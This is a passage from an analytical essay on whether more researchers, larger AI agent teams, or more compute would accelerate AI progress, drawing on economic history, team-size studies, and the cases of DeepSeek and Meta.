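| 100 times as many | 2.5 times | 10 times |

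After staff doubles once, the two are almost identical, so evidence from modest increases can't distinguish between them. They diverge when many more people join. The project can never go more than 2.5 times as fast, however many people work on it.

### A ceiling on useful effort

In July 2026, Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, built a growth model around this kind of limit. With a constant λ, every doubling of researchers raises the pace of discovery by the same factor, so a large enough crowd could achieve any pace. He finds that implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

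In his model, useful research effort is limited by either the supply of researchers and equipment or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods that let people divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. For the factory, it might be an accurate simulator on which many engineers can test changes at once. In AI, it includes Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, while faster chips shorten the sequential part of each experiment. A field's current tools limit how much effort it can use, and somebody has to invent better tools to raise that limit.

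Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than this ceiling did. On that view, a government could double the number of human researchers without reaching it. His main concern is AI systems that do research, because their number could grow much faster. In the standard account, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms, and progress keeps accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

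- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard account holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it climb indefinitely.

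He doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI. Automated researchers should have a higher ceiling than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without onboarding. He expects this to be a large one-time gain.

Trammell proposes locating the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The fixed period matters because a longer study would mix up the limits of parallel work with the growing difficulty of the problem.

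### What larger groups of AI agents achieve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 copies of a small Chinese model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including speeding up chip software and writing formal proofs. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 did.

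Sharing discoveries on a forum helped small teams, but the benefit did not continue indefinitely as teams grew. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. One reason was copying, which draws a large team towards a single approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Putting one agent in charge worsened results on three tasks because the others had to wait for it.

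The drop between 64 and 100 agents rests on only a few runs, and in the largest teams the forum's index no longer listed every post. A better forum might have prevented the drop, which would fit Trammell's idea that the ceiling depends on tools. *Agensh* (2026) reports no such drop with a different way of organizing agents. Its agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points.

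The benefit of adding workers also depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent by 21% on a programming-contest problem. At training a small language model, the task closest to the one Trammell suggested, they did no better than one. Human researchers are less alike than copies of one model and may duplicate less of each other's work, but they take far longer to train and brief.

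## What happened when a field's number of researchers suddenly changed?

Sudden changes in a field's number of researchers show the effect of extra researchers better than long-run growth figures do. Political upheavals have moved scientists for reasons that had little to do with which fields were about to flourish, so economists can compare the fields or departments that gained or lost people with similar ones that didn't.

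### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet government kept its mathematicians apart from Western ones. Officials opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

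*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) comp ​ares American mathematicians who had worked in Soviet-style fields with those who had worked on subjects the Soviets neglected. From 1992, an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with no overlap. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But few Americans had so much overlap. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the highest overlap among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, so most losses were much smaller.

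The newcomers brought valuable ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times that a Soviet visitor was helping with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But there were hardly any new jobs. The number of full-time mathematicians in departments that award doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990–91 and 1994–95, and federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly after inflation. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help settle the émigrés, and all 54 refused. Young Americans in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing, and others moved to weaker universities.

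Borjas and Doran also estimated the effect on the total number of papers. Based on their earlier careers, American mathematicians were expected to publish 9,482 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. They published 8,875 and the émigrés added 371, for a total of 9,245 after rounding. The shortfall could be due to chance. So could the result of a longer calculation, up to 2008, in which the total was 284 papers a year above the expected figure.

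This evidence against mobilization is weaker than it looks. The émigrés amounted to about 1.5% of the American mathematicians active in the late 1980s, so even a proportional gain in output would have been hard to detect. The figures for the 1990s are too low for all the émigrés' papers to have been a net addition, but the calculation over a longer period doesn't rule that out. The comparison group, Americans whose work overlapped least with Soviet mathematics, published 39% more than expected in the 1990s. If they gained jobs or journal space that Soviet-style fields lost, comparing the two groups exaggerates the harm.

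### German chemists and American patents

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examined what happened to American invention in the émigrés' fields.

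The US patent office sorts inventions into classes by technology. Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes in which an émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did, excluding the émigrés' own patents from the count. In the émigré classes, American inventors' patents rose from 149 per class per year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other classes, they rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each technology, they estimated the extra gain in the émigré classes at 75 patents per class per year, or 31%.

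The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, so the economists predicted the émigrés' fields from those in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. Those chemists had chosen their fields before they had any reason to consider American prospects. This method gives a gain of 71%, perhaps because anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields.

The gain came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, while established American inventors didn't become more productive. An extra 58 newcomers entered each class every year, and about three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' collaborators show the same pattern. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. The effect built up slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or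 more after the émigrés arrived.

The estimates become much less certain when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue on its earlier trend, and many of the yearly effects are then indistinguishable from zero. The gain is also a lot to credit to 26 professors, only 13 of whom patented in the United States. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes makes about 4,500 a year, although this counts some patents more than once. Younger chemists came too (Moser and colleagues identify 34), but some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

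### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The universities that the émigrés left provide a test of the opposite change, a loss of researchers. Some German science departments lost many more people to the dismissals than others did, and Allied bombing later destroyed only some departments' buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the value of people with that of facilities.

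A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research (a standard deviation measures how much output normally varies), and the loss lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it recovered. Earlier work by Waldinger, which Moser and colleagues summarize, helps to explain why losing scientists had a lasting effect. The professors who stayed published about as much as before, but the departments hired less able replacements. Filling the empty posts therefore didn't restore output, so headcount alone can be a misleading measure of a programme's success.

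Science in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI research does, so the fourfold difference may not carry over. The kind of equipment also matters. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* studies scientists whose laboratories suffered fires, floods and explosions. Those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, while those who lost specialized equipment and materials built up over years had a large and lasting fall in output. By analogy, an AI company that could buy more chips might recover more easily from losing a building full of standard ones than from losing its training software and records of past experiments.

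Waldinger's result also concerns the loss of established experts. Adding trainees is a different matter, and the best-known recent case is in medicine.

### Doubling a research budget in five years

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, research funding grew by 76%. The budget then stayed almost flat, so by 2007 it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

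*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the number of postdocs, researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts, grew rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, said the doubling "did not appear to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research."

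There was no comparison group, however, so nobody knows how much research American laboratories would have produced without the extra money. A count of papers may also miss improvements in quality. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a better-controlled study, in which Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. The grant made only a small difference to how much they published. That may be partly because the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, in which case the study understates the value of research funding as a whole.

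When the growth stopped, the enlarged workforce had to compete for fewer grants. The success rate for first-time applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006, and the rate for previously funded scientists fell from 35% to 24%. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing each other's work.

After a surge in researchers, a field tends to cut training places even if its budget stays the same. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it has to train about 160 a year. It then needs only 75 a year to stay at 1,500, so more than half of the training places disappear. If the field grows over ten years instead, it trains about 112 a year and loses only a third of the places when growth stops.

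Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend steady growth. They argue that disruption rises faster than the size of the expansion, so setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. Their advice suits a government that wants a larger research system at the lowest long-run cost. A government in a race might reasonably accept the higher cost, but only if the new researchers become productive in time to matter.

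### When the money becomes higher pay

Extra money may not even buy many extra researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen cite the economist Goolsbee's 1998 argument that when trained people are scarce, a rise in research funding goes partly into higher pay, because employers compete for the same scientists. The budget then grows faster than the amount of research.

Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each, a total of $500 million, and the government adds $250 million. At the old pay, that would hire 500 more people. But suppose each 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.5% more researchers, a supply elasticity of 0.5. Pay then has to rise to about $655,000, and the $750 million employs 1,145 people. The budget has grown by 50% but employs only 14% more researchers. With a λ of 0.5, the pace of discovery rises by 7%.

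| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in researchers | Rise in pace if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 14% |
| Unlimited supply at current pay | 0% | 50% | 22% |

Official figures could overstate the field's growth. At $655,000 each, the government's $250 million pays for 382 researchers, and a minister could announce 382 new posts. But if the other employers' budgets stay at $500 million, they can afford only 763 people instead of 1,000. The field has then gained only 145 researchers, because the other 237 came from those employers.

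The NIH doubling fits the argument only weakly. NIH spending grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for biomedical research prices. Research prices, which include more than pay, therefore rose only about 6% relative to consumer prices. One likely reason is that laboratories could recruit from abroad. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born overseas, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. A country that restricts immigration, or recruits only citizens for security reasons, should expect more of its money to go to higher pay.

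Pay in frontier AI is already very high. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $1.2 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had by the end of September. The true average was higher because it had fewer employees during those six months. The figure covers every role and may include share awards, and a new graduate would cost less than an established researcher. At $1.2 million each, 5,000 recruits would cost about $6 billion a year, and more if bidding for them raised pay.

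High pay shows that companies value AI researchers, but not how many more people would enter the field if pay rose further. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't settle the question either, because a single company can grow quickly by hiring from its rivals without adding researchers to the field. If newcomers are less able than existing researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu's findings suggest, the gain from adding them is smaller still.

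### The years it takes to train a researcher

The supply of researchers responds more to pay over time, because higher pay draws in students who eventually graduate. This takes a very long time in biomedicine, where scientists won their first major independent NIH grant at an average age of 43 in 2005, up from 35 in 1970.

A doctorate usually takes about five years, although AI companies don't require such a long apprenticeship. A student who starts one in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, but OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by 2028. A programme that relies on new doctoral students therefore can't do much to bring that date forward, although it could help a country that expects the AI race to last into the 2030s.

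In the short run, how much the supply of AI researchers responds to higher pay depends mainly on how many physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can and will switch fields. Experienced immigrants need even less preparation than people switching fields, and they also teach. Borjas and Doran found that students of Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though the émigrés may have attracted better students.

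### New knowledge, and room to use it

The Soviet mathematicians and the German chemists brought knowledge that Americans lacked. Such knowledge can matter even when the number of researchers stays the same. The First World War, and the boycott of scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers that followed, cut researchers off from recent work abroad. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that scientists who had relied on foreign research then became less productive than those who had relied on research from their own country. In the NIH doubling, by contrast, most of the additional people were postdocs in existing laboratories, who added labour but probably fewer unfamiliar ideas.

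The two groups of émigrés entered fields that differed in how much they could grow. Mathematics departments had an almost fixed number of posts, so each émigré who took one left fewer for Americans. Chemical invention could expand, and thousands of new inventors entered the émigrés' fields. The NIH doubling created many temporary posts but few independent ones, and the budget stopped growing before most of the trainees could start their own laboratories.

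The contrast between the émigrés may come partly from how economists measured output. Journals have limited space, so a new paper can displace another, but there is no limit on the number of patents. The mathematicians might have advanced their subject more than the paper counts suggest. Even so, both conditions plausibly apply to frontier AI. For example, a Chinese or American researcher who changes countries may bring methods that the new employer hasn't discovered.

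AI companies can create jobs much more easily than mathematics departments could in the 1990s, so a new hire needn't displace anyone. But if a company hires 500 people and gets no more chips, the new hires can run experiments only by taking chips from their colleagues, much as the Soviet émigrés took jobs that would otherwise have gone to young Americans.

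## Do small teams make the breakthroughs and large teams develop them?

A government that pays for more researchers also has to decide how to group them. It could put 1,000 people in one national laboratory or split them into 200 teams of five. A well-known line of research suggests that small teams tend to open new directions, while large teams tend to extend existing ones. If so, a single large project would be a poor way to find the next major idea in AI, though it might be a good way to develop existing ones.

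### Scoring a paper by what later authors stop citing

The research relies on the disruption index, the measure that Chu and Evans used in their study of large fields. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who introduced it in 2017, assumed that later authors stop citing work that a new paper has made obsolete but keep citing work that it has only refined. The formula is:

D = (ni − nj) / (ni + nj + nk)

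Here ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nj is the number that cite both, and nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D runs from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive and one with a negative score developmental.

Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper. Seven of them cite none of its references and three cite them too, while another ten papers cite the references but not the paper. D is then (7 − 3) / (7 + 3 + 10), or 0.2. If no later paper had cited the references, D would be 1.

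James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 on the disruption index, which puts it in the top 1%. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6% because most papers score very close to zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, object to this comparison. The DNA paper had two authors and cited six works, while the genome paper had more than 200 authors and cited 452. The gap in their scores could come from the length of the reference lists as much as from the size of the teams.

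### The case for small teams

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For software, it counted copying another project's code as a citation. In all three domains, larger teams produced less disruptive work on average.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 draft, found that solo authors were about as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one.

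These gaps look large because they compare rankings, but they are tiny on the index's own scale. Wu and colleagues fitted a line to scientists' papers in which D falls by 0.00027 for each extra author, or about 0.0024 from one author to ten. Because so many papers score close to zero, a shift that small can still move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

Some of the difference arises because large teams have different members and study different subjects. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, the slope shrank to 0.00018 per author, and to 0.00017 when they also accounted for topic, using a program that turned each title and abstract into 100 numbers. About 60% of the effect therefore remained when the same person moved between small and large teams on similar subjects. This isn't an experiment, though, and a scientist might join a large team because the project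 extends earlier work.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent successes. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams may be less willing to risk failure because they need a steady stream of funding and results. John Walsh, who studies innovation, similarly argued in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that people in small teams are more willing to take chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

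The patent result depends on who supplied the citations. In the 2009 data, larger teams' patents were less disruptive when Wu and colleagues used applicants' citations, but more disruptive when they used patent examiners' citations. They preferred applicants' citations because examiners tend to list competing inventions rather than those an inventor built on.

The evidence is also weak for computing. The pattern for papers held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database covered only journals. Fewer than 1% of its articles on AI had more than six authors, so it contains almost no evidence about AI teams of the size that builds frontier models.

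### Missing references and growing lists

The index attracted much more criticism after Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it in 2023 to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the three reported that average scores fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

One problem is missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nj and nk are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with perfect scores in the data behind the 2023 study. In random samples of those with no recorded references, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. These errors were more common in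 older records, so they made early science look more disruptive. Leaving out the perfect scores removed almost all of the decline for papers and much of it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics' database contained a lot of material that isn't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, the average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Nature published the two sides' arguments in August 2026. Curry and Waltman, who don't take a side, note that the exchange has not settled the debate.

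Missing references could distort comparisons between small and large teams as well. Editorials and book reviews usually have a single author and few references, so a database that includes them will make solo authors look more disruptive than they are.

The other problem is that reference lists have grown. Suppose the paper in the earlier example had also cited a famous work that 180 other papers cite. If the ten papers that cite this paper don't cite the famous work, nk rises from 10 to 190 and D drops from 0.2 to 0.02, although the paper's contribution is the same. The average article in Nature cited 7 works in 1970 and 51 in 2020, so scores would have drifted towards zero even if science had not changed.

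Petersen and colleagues tested this with a journal that published the same kind of research in two formats. From 2011 to 2015, *PNAS* offered a longer, online-only format, in which articles cited 57 works on average, compared with 41 in the standard format. Articles in the two formats were cited about equally often and had teams of similar size. Scores in the longer format were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in the number of references accounted for the entire gap.

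### How much of the team-size result survives?

Petersen and colleagues re-examined team size using 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After they accounted for references and citations, larger teams scored slightly higher. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, traced this result to how long their critics had counted citations, because papers by small teams often take longer to attract attention. Using 676,831 papers from 2005, they found that larger teams scored higher on disruption after five years of citations but lower after twenty. In other groups of papers, the small-team advantage appeared after about ten years.

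That defence matters less to a government in a race, because a discovery that takes more than ten years to change its field may come too late to affect who reaches an AI milestone first. But AI companies may adopt a discovery sooner than academics cite it.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) challenged the result more directly. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. The trend then reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive on the same index.

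Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on six collections of recognized breakthroughs, including one of computer science papers that had won "test of time" awards for lasting influence. If one of these award winners and an ordinary paper are chosen at random, the original index ranks the award winner higher 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The new measure does so 94% of the time.

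In response, Wu and two colleagues argue in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) that the new measure identifies important papers but can't tell whether they disrupted or developed their field. For example, a team led by Wolfgang Ketterle extended an earlier discovery by creating a state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate from sodium atoms. Their paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classes as developmental, the new measure classes 106 as disruptive.

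A highly cited paper will nearly always have a positive average score, because most reference lists include many little-cited works. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 20. At most 20 of the 100 citing papers can also cite that reference, so the pair must score at least 0.6. Papers by larger teams receive more citations, so the rise in average score with team size may partly reflect citation counts rather than disruption.

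The explanation based on reference lists is also incomplete. In Huang and Xie's figures for the 2000s, solo authors cited 33 works on average, teams of four cited 28 and teams of ten or more cited 35. Longer lists could help explain why the largest teams score low, but average length doesn't explain why solo authors score higher than teams of four. Solo authors could still have many very short lists despite their higher average.

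The claim that large teams develop existing ideas has held up better than the claim that small teams make breakthroughs. Among papers with the same number of references, Lin and colleagues found that teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. But they didn't report the same test for the most disruptive papers, which matter more to a government hoping for a breakthrough. Whether small teams produce more of those papers depends on how disruption is measured and how long citations are counted. Huang and Xie's data on Nobel-winning papers suggest that small teams may not. Those papers had an average of 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for others from the same fields and decades.

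### Many small teams in a large workforce

A country can double its AI workforce while keeping every team the same size, so even if small teams are more disruptive, that is not an argument against adding researchers. The disruption index describes individual papers and doesn't measure how much a whole country discovers.

Suppose the 72% advantage of solo authors is real and a lone researcher takes five times as long to write a paper as a team of five. Five researchers working separately would then write as many papers as they would together, but 1.72 times as many highly disruptive ones. If a lone researcher takes 8.6 times as long, working separately yields no more highly disruptive papers than working as a team. Some projects also need skills that no one person has, so a lone researcher can't complete them.

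James Evans, one of the researchers behind the 2019 study, recommended in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders pay for "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". He compared this approach to venture capital, in which most investments fail and a few succeed spectacularly. But disconnected teams are more likely to duplicate each other's work, and they still face the crowding that Chu and Evans found in large fields.

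A state programme may struggle to get more disruptive work by funding small teams. Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. They suggest that reviewers may favour safe proposals, that applicants may write proposals to suit the reviewers, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it submitted. If so, capping the number of people on each grant wouldn't be enough for a government that wants new directions. It would have to let its teams change course and accept many failures.

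Small and large teams can also depend on each other. Wu and colleagues found that successful large teams later built on the successful work of small ones. A national programme might therefore start with many small groups, then move people to whichever results looked promising.

### Who wrote the turning points in AI?

Some of AI's best-known papers fit that sequence. Three researchers at the University of Toronto wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success led much of the field to take up deep learning. Eight people, most of them at Google, wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which showed how much a far larger transformer could do, had 31 authors.

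It is easy to choose famous papers that fit a pattern and leave out those that don't. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional player at the board game Go, was a breakthrough with 20 authors. Lists of turning points also leave out the small teams whose ideas failed, and author counts leave out other people who contributed. The transformer's inventors built on earlier academic work on attention, a way for a network to focus on the relevant parts of its input, and had the support of Google's engineers and computers.

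The early breakthroughs also needed little computing power. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, and the larger of the two main transformer models trained on eight chips in three and a half days. A few people could run the decisive experiment. GPT-3 needed a large cluster of chips, as well as engineers to keep it running. Its longer author list may therefore reflect the scale of the experiment rather than any effect of team size on originality.

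Small teams may still have room to make discoveries in AI. Park and colleagues note that several studies found disruption increasing in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, while it declined elsewhere. But a small team without a large company's chips can't prove an idea that works only in very large models.

### DeepSeek, a small company with long author lists

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small group that challenged much larger rivals. Its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, made many people doubt that the United States had a secure lead. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a 2025 Hoover Institution report by Johnston and Zegart, covers the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Anthropic had about four times that many employees at the end of 2024.

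Author lists are an imprecise measure of staff size. DeepSeek's V3 report lists data annotators and business staff as well as researchers and engineers, and some employees may not appear on any paper. Still, DeepSeek was a small organization by the standards of frontier AI.

The clearest results from Wu and colleagues concern teams of one to ten people. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers each had well over 100 authors, so its team was not small in that sense. DeepSeek's success shows that a company with a few hundred people can come close to the frontier, but not that five people can.

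A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4, which raised the total to 356 authors. That total is 60% higher than a year earlier, but the increase overstates the company's growth because people who have left are still counted. Both counts include a core of 31 top contributors, 14% of the authors in the first and 9% in the second. DeepSeek seems to have added people around a core of constant size, although the 31 may not be the same people.

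That core was unusually accomplished. Johnston and Zegart found that its members averaged more than 1,500 citations, which contradicts the popular belief that inexperienced graduates built DeepSeek's models. A few very highly cited people could account for much of that average. Even so, a government that matched DeepSeek's headcount without comparable people should not expect the same result.

DeepSeek also didn't depend much on researchers trained abroad. More than half of the 223 authors had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. Only about a quarter had experience in the United States, and Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of these had spent just one year there. This suggests that a country can train a frontier workforce largely at home, given enough time.

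DeepSeek also benefited from other companies' research. It built its models on the transformer, and the design of its first language model largely followed Llama, which Meta had released openly. Four months before R1 appeared, OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length could greatly improve its answers. OpenAI kept the method secret, but DeepSeek knew that the goal was achievable. Catching up this way probably takes fewer people than making the advances first, so DeepSeek's headcount is a poor estimate of how many people it takes to extend the frontier.

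### What Meta's recruits achieved

In 2025, Meta tried to hire a small group of top researchers away from its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At that price, a government would spend $1 billion to hire ten people.

The recruits did not give Meta a lasting lead. In November 2026, about 16 months after the hiring peaked, Anthropic had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

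The hiring may still have helped. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025, and the company might have fallen further behind without the recruits. A new team also takes time to reach full speed, and Meta's rivals kept improving. The outcome is evidence that hiring a few famous researchers can't quickly secure first place, but it doesn't show that talent is unimportant.

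DeepSeek and Meta are hard to compare, even though DeepSeek seemed to get more from its researchers with less money. The two companies started from different positions and had different aims. DeepSeek became famous by nearly matching existing models, while Meta wanted to overtake everyone. Meta also had far more chips. A company that offers a researcher $100 million will usually provide plenty of computing power too, so outsiders can't tell how much of any later success comes from the researcher and how much from the chips.

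## Does a shortage of computing power limit what extra researchers can do?

A company that doubles its research staff without buying chips halves the experimental compute available to each researcher. The new researchers can still help by choosing ideas more carefully, designing smaller tests and stopping hopeless runs early. How much they add depends on how far that kind of thinking can replace experiments.

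### Why small experiments can mislead

Small models take little computing power to train, but some methods work only in large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five AI researchers, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. This method works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team with only enough computing power for the older sizes might have abandoned it. Companies therefore test promising changes in near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the computing power of the largest training runs.

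Some major advances showed their value in tiny training runs. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained it with roughly a ten-millionth of the compute of a recent frontier run. But nobody knows how many good ideas researchers dropped after a small-scale test failed.

Compute can also limit the value of a discovery after researchers have made it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing until the company has more training compute. Real methods probably don't hit such a hard limit, but a surge of researchers could still produce some methods that no company yet has enough compute to exploit.

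### How companies divide their compute

Companies use only a small part of their research and development compute for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for its released models. The other $4.5 billion went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and similar work, so not all of it tested new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

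A government can't free up much compute for experiments by postponing final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final runs in 2024, it would have had only 11% more compute for everything else.

The split also affects who leads. Epoch AI points out that because most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor that learns this could reproduce the results for a fraction of the price. A government that pays for many more experiments may therefore help its rivals catch up.

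### A formula for combining people and compute

Some models of AI progress include only labour or only computing power as an input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a scenario in which cognitive labour alone drives progress, and calls this a critical assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. Doubling the number of researchers would double research effort in the first model but leave it unchanged in the second.

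Economists have a formula that covers both extremes and everything between them:

research effort = [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of researchers and K is experimental compute, both as multiples of today's level. The weight w reflects how much researchers contribute at present. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits effort if σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^w × K^(1−w). When σ is 0, effort equals the smaller of L and K.

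With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K). Doubling the number of researchers without adding compute then gives 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33 times the effort. The table shows the results for other values of σ, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with ten times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
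|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
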